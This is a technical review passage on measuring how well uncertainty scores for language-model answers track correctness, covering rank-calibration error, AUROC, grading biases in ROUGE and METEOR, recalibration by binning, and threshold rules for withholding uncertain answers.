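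Ties may account for much of this gap, since the binned RCE estimate penalizes measures that give many answers the same value. At a low temperature, a model's answers repeat more often, so more questions should have the same degree score. If ties inflate degree's RCE, it should fall as the temperature rises, and it does, from 0.210 to 0.059 for GPT-3.5 and, between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, from 0.062 to 0.027 for Llama-2-chat. Though indirect, this evidence is a reason not to treat the 0.126 as proof that degree is a much worse signal than NLL.

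The two metrics disagree more on SQuAD. For the base Llama-2 model, eccentricity looks uninformative by both metrics, with a CMA near 1/2 and an RCE near its chance level. But degree has an RCE of 0.139, far better than chance, and a CMA of 0.453, slightly worse than chance.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Half of a model's answers have low uncertainty; of these, 40% have a correctness score of 1 and 60% have a score of 0.2. The other half have high uncertainty, and all score 0.4. The low-uncertainty answers score higher on average, at 0.52 against 0.4, so the RCE is 0. But a randomly chosen low-uncertainty answer scores lower than a high-uncertainty one 60% of the time, and the CMA is 0.41. Someone who wants the highest average score should trust the low-uncertainty answers, provided the distances between correctness scores are meaningful.

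Across SQuAD, 23 of the 60 CMA values are below 1/2, while all 120 values for the other two datasets are above it. Walz and colleagues suggest that a reading test creates uncertainty about the exact wording of an answer as well as about the facts. The correctness score also seems to matter, since all 23 low values come from the Llama models graded with METEOR or ROUGE. For the degree measure on the base model, CMA is 0.624 with BERT similarity and 0.453 with ROUGE-L, so whether the measure appears to work depends on the correctness score.

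CMA is easier to interpret than RCE because it has a fixed chance level and tests. But neither metric can detect faults in the correctness scores, because both are computed using those scores as ground truth.

### When the correctness score is biased

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied what such faults do to AUROC. They begin with errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty measure. Let p be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and q the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

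measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With p and q both at 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move toward 0.5 but stay in the same order. As long as p + q is above 1, such errors don't favour any uncertainty measure, given enough data.

Errors in the correctness score become a problem when the same feature of an answer affects both those errors and the uncertainty. For example, if the score often marks correct long answers as wrong, an uncertainty measure that rises with length will appear to detect errors, and its AUROC will be too high. If the bias runs the other way, the AUROC will be too low. These distortions differ between uncertainty measures, so they can change the ranking, and collecting more answers does not remove them.

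Santilli and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested eight uncertainty measures with seven correctness scores, using four models and four datasets. The common F1 form of ROUGE-L penalizes extra words and so favours short answers. Counting an answer's words or characters was a competitive uncertainty measure under scores based on word overlap or text embeddings, but it came last when language models judged correctness.

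To see which correctness scores to trust, the team had four people rate each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with the raters. The team recommends using such judges after checking them against human ratings on each new task. The team asked for answers in complete sentences, so their length could vary more than in Huang and colleagues' TriviaQA test, where most answers were a few words long.

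The proof concerns AUROC, but removing the threshold does not remove the bias. The bias carries over directly to CMA, which averages AUROCs. RCE averages the correctness scores in each bin, so any bias in the scores ends up in the averages. For example, a correctness score might deduct 0.05 for every extra word in a set of equally good answers. If NLL rises with length, the average score will fall steadily from the lowest-NLL bin to the highest, and NLL will have an RCE near 0 even though it tracks only length.

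Huang and colleagues define ROUGE as recall, which does not penalize extra words. This avoids F1's particular bias, but a model can score well by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one. This might contribute to the low CMAs on SQuAD, where a rambling answer that repeats much of the passage would match the reference and also have a high NLL.

Length may also explain the odd TriviaQA results with METEOR. METEOR's standard formula gives an exact one-word match a score of 0.5 and an exact two-word match 0.94. It therefore favors longer answers, while NLL assigns them higher uncertainty. For GPT-3.5, switching from ROUGE-L to METEOR lowers NLL's CMA from 0.783 to 0.621 and semantic entropy's from 0.791 to 0.645. Degree, which does not use the probability of the whole answer, falls less, from 0.780 to 0.681. RCE also gets much worse for NLL and semantic entropy but hardly changes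 for the three graph measures. What looks like a quirk of METEOR thus affects both CMA and RCE.

### Which measures work best on newer models?

The poor results for verbalized confidence in 2024 come from one model and one simple prompt, which Huang and colleagues say they did not try to optimize. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that can be graded without a similarity score. They compared three signals: the percentage a model states, the average probability of its tokens, and the hedging in its wording, such as "probably" or "might", which a second language model converts into a number.

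Hedging worked best on average, with an AUROC and an ECE each about 10% better than the next-best signal's. The models' stated percentages became more informative as the models grew larger. The hedging result calls for caution because Tao and colleagues checked the second model's judgments only in a small experiment. That model also tended to give high uncertainty to answers from small models that ignored the instructions. Many of those answers were wrong, so some of hedging's apparent performance comes from spotting malformed answers.

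The same study found almost no correlation across models between calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, especially when uncertainty came from hedging. This supports Huang and colleagues' argument that ECE needs to be paired with a second metric that measures ranking.

Evidence from 2026 is more favourable to NLL. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided imperfect correctness scores by using tasks with only one right answer, which a computer can work out, such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and graded each element of the output, such as one number in a matrix, by exact match.

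Measures based on token probabilities were better than verbalized confidence at both calibration and ranking. The sum of the log-probabilities of an element's tokens, which is NLL with its sign reversed, was the best at ranking. Length bias in the grading cannot explain this result, although longer elements may really be harder to get right. The study's main comparisons did not include hedging, so it does not contradict the 2025 result.

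The two studies conflict on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Tao and colleagues found that these models were, on average, slightly better at ranking their answers than models without reasoning. Amit and colleagues compared matched pairs of models and found that reasoning made answers more accurate but lowered AUROC by 23%. Matched pairs better isolate the effect of reasoning, but Amit and colleagues examined parts of long, structured outputs, while Tao and colleagues graded single multiple-choice answers. A measure that ranks answers well for one model may therefore need retesting when the model's developer adds reasoning.

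## What does a low error tell someone deciding whether to trust an answer?

A low rank-calibration error (RCE) describes thousands of answers together, but a user usually has to decide what to do with just one. Huang and colleagues illustrate the metric at the level of individual answers with two TriviaQA questions that GPT-3.5 answered.

### Two answers

The first question is what NASA had announced finding on Mars. The reference answer is flowing water, but the model wrote "Possible signs of life", which is at the 93rd percentile of uncertainty by NLL and the 81st by semantic entropy. The second question is which singer had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". The model's correct answer, Roberta Flack, is at the 5th percentile by NLL but the 86th by semantic entropy. Semantic entropy therefore ranks the right answer as less reliable than the wrong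 one. Huang and colleagues point out that this fits with NLL having the lower RCE.

The pair illustrates a good and a bad ordering, but it cannot validate a metric based on averages. Suppose semantic entropy were perfectly rank-calibrated, with 60% of answers right at the 81st percentile of entropy and 55% at the 86th. If someone drew one answer from each group, the first would be wrong and the second right 22% of the time (0.4 × 0.55), as in the Mars and Flack pair, even though the RCE was zero.

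Cases that count against NLL are just as easy to find. The paper's appendix lists 49 answers with their percentiles. NLL puts "B and F", a wrong answer about musical notes, at the 69th percentile of uncertainty, and "Ross Kemp", a correct answer about Rebekah Brooks's former husband, at the 75th. On the Mars question, degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity all put the wrong answer at the 96th percentile or above. They flag the error more strongly than NLL does, although all three have a higher RCE on this dataset.

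The longer list favours NLL overall. Every plainly wrong answer in it is at the 69th percentile or higher by NLL, and most of the right ones are lower. But the list can't be a random sample of TriviaQA, because only four of its 49 answers have a semantic entropy below the median, and a random sample would have about half. Since most of the 49 answers are right, including so many with high entropy makes semantic entropy look bad.

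### What a percentile leaves out

An answer at the 93rd percentile has an NLL at least as high as that of 93% of the model's answers on TriviaQA, which does not mean it has a 93% chance of being wrong. Most answers near the 93rd percentile may still be right if the model is right 98% of the time, and most near the 5th percentile may be wrong if it is right only 20% of the time. The percentile also depends on the other questions, because the same answer would rank as less uncertain in a harder set.

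People often need to know the probability that an answer is right. Someone who gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one should act only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. With a measure that has an RCE of zero, this person can tell which of two answers is more likely to be right, but not whether either one's chance is above 80%.

### Replacing scores with average correctness

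Theorem 1 says that a perfectly rank-calibrated measure can be converted into probabilities without changing the order of its values. Most measures are not perfectly rank-calibrated, so Huang and colleagues use histogram binning, which can also correct the order:

1. Split the graded answers at random into a calibration half and a test half.
2. Divide the range of uncertainty values into bins that hold equal numbers of answers.
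3. Compute the average correctness of the calibration answers in each bin.
4. Replace the uncertainty of each test answer with its bin's average, and compute the RCE on the test half.

The new score is higher for better answers. In the earlier five-bin example, average correctness was 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, from the least uncertain bin to the most. After the replacement, answers in the third bin score 0.8 and rank above those in the second, which score 0.7. If the test half follows the same pattern, the RCE falls to zero.

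Two other common methods convert scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits steps that never reverse the original order. Huang and colleagues write that neither will improve rank-calibration, because monotone transformations leave RCE unchanged. This is correct for Platt scaling if the curve slopes the right way, because the answers then stay in the same order.

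It is not quite correct for isotonic regression, because the steps can be flat and the paper's theorem covers only strictly monotone functions. In the five-bin example, isotonic regression would give the second and third bins a shared value of 0.75. The wrong order would become a tie, and the RCE would be zero by its definition. Histogram binning would instead swap the two bins, which helps if the third bin really is better but hurts if it only looked better by chance.

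These are some of the results for semantic entropy with GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.0.

| Dataset | Correctness score | RCE before | RCE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | METEOR | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Natural Questions | ROUGE-L | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| SQuAD | ROUGE-L | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| Meadow | BERT similarity | 0.177 | 0.083 |
| Meadow | ROUGE-L | 0.113 | 0.063 |

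The RCE fell by 42% to 80% in all 24 settings the team reports. It stayed highest on Meadow, probably because that dataset has only 1,000 papers. With 20 bins, each half would have 25 titles per bin, so the averages from one half are noisy estimates of the other's.

The large improvement with METEOR is less impressive than it looks. Semantic entropy already had a low RCE when the same answers were graded with ROUGE-L. Because METEOR favours longer answers, the binning may partly reflect which entropy values go with short ones. The new score would then predict METEOR better without being a better guide to whether an answer is right.

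Binning also can't distinguish between answers within a bin, so "Roberta Flack" would get the same value as every other answer with similar entropy, including the wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues say the repair is specific to one benchmark and leave a more general method to future work. A conversion learned from quiz questions could be badly off for medical questions, where the same entropy might correspond to a different accuracy. To use the method, someone would need graded answers to questions like their own.

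### When should a system refuse to answer?

A system can automatically refuse to answer when its uncertainty score is too high. Dobriban's review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains how to set the threshold. The developer collects prompts that resemble those of future users and were not used to train the model. The model answers each one, and the developer records the score, such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

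With 99 such prompts and a 10% limit on refusals, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The system refuses whenever a new answer's score is above it. For n prompts and a limit of α, the rule is

threshold = the k-th smallest score, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The new score and the 99 old ones make 100 scores. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The system refuses only at ranks 91 to 100, so the probability of a refusal is 10%, whatever model and scoring method it uses.

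The 10% is an average over the sets of prompts that the developer might have collected. The long-run refusal rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 prompts and about 1 point for sets of 999. The guarantee no longer holds if users start sending different kinds of prompts. Harder questions could push the refusal rate well above 10%.

This procedure doesn't check whether the answers are right. The limit on refusals would hold even if the score were a random number. If a model is right 80% of the time and uses a random score to refuse 10% of prompts, the answers it still gives will be right about 80% of the time.

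| Answers that the system withholds | Accuracy of the remaining answers |
|---|---|
| A random 10% | 80% |
| Only wrong answers | 89% |
| Only right answers | 78% |

All three systems meet the same limit, but only the second makes its answers more reliable, because of how its score orders the answers. RCE is meant to assess this ordering. If a score is rank-calibrated, the withheld answers are worse on average than the rest, although the gap may be tiny because RCE doesn't measure its size.

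A low but nonzero RCE offers less assurance than an RCE of zero. RCE averages over all levels of uncertainty, while a refusal rule depends on whether the most uncertain answers are ranked correctly. For example, if 20 equal-sized bins are in perfect order except that the most uncertain bin has the best answers, the RCE is 0.10. That is lower than the 0.126 of the degree measure for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, yet a system that refused the most uncertain 5% of prompts would withhold its best answers.

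The indication diagram would show such a fault. In Huang and colleagues' diagram for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, eccentricity is too pessimistic at high uncertainty, where many of the answers are good. A refusal rule based on eccentricity would withhold some of them. Anyone choosing a measure for this purpose should look at the diagram near the intended threshold, or measure the accuracy of the answers that remain after refusals.

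A guarantee about correctness requires graded answers. Dobriban describes a method in which one language model deletes claims from an answer step by step, and a second model checks the remaining text against a reference answer. The developer uses graded examples to choose how many deletions to make, so that the remaining text has, say, a 90% probability of containing no contradicted claim. This guarantee is closer to what a user wants, but it depends on how accurately the second model grades.

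### Dobriban's view of the field

Dobriban's review starts from the fact that generative models draw their output from learned probability distributions. By default, this output has no guarantee of being correct or safe. Calculators and web search can make a model more reliable, but the model can still use them incorrectly. He sees statistical methods as wrappers that developers can put around a model and tune to meet explicit limits on errors. In 2025 most of these methods were still research, and mainstream products usually did not include them. He thought it was not yet clear how useful they would be.

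The review discusses rank-calibration briefly in its section on uncertainty. Dobriban first describes building a separate predictor of the probability that an answer is right, which might need a lot of graded data. He writes that less data may still be enough to approximately achieve rank-calibration, a weaker property in which average accuracy rises with the predicted probability, and he cites the 2024 paper.

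Dobriban presents rank-calibration as a fallback for when full calibration is out of reach. A score may already rank answers in the right order without any fitting, which supports his point, but checking the order still requires graded answers.

### Use by other researchers

Walz and colleagues and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* later computed RCE. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, from April 2025, only lists it among other metrics. Its short definition of RCE describes a difference between uncertainty values and expected accuracy and does not mention ranks, so a reader who followed it literally would compute something closer to ECE and run into the problem of incompatible scales again.

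Other evaluations from 2026 use older metrics. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to reason about their own uncertainty and reports ECE and AUROC, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each answer is right. It also reports how well predicted uncertainties rank-correlate with target uncertainties, but not with answer quality.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 uncertainty methods with seven metrics, including AUROC, AUARC and ECE but not RCE. One result shows the risk of applying ECE to scores that are not probabilities. For a small Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, eccentricity had the lowest ECE of the 16 methods compared, but its AUROC was 0.37, which is worse than chance. Someone who looked only at ECE would choose a score that tends to rank wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. AUROC was enough to reveal this problem without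 RCE.

Their overall ranking also differs from the RCE ranking for GPT-3.5. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, degree and eigenvalue had the best average results, followed by the probability of the whole answer, which gives the same order as NLL. The two studies used different models and metrics, so the difference does not show that either ranking is wrong.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a November survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), covers 159 papers. Of these, 146 tested uncertainty scores against the correctness of answers, and 81 of those reported only ranking metrics, such as AUROC and the area under rejection curves. For graded correctness, the survey lists ordinary correlation coefficients. RCE does not appear in its main discussion of metrics.

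RCE's absence there is not evidence that researchers considered and rejected it. Many of them grade answers only as right or wrong, so they have less reason to look for an alternative to AUROC.
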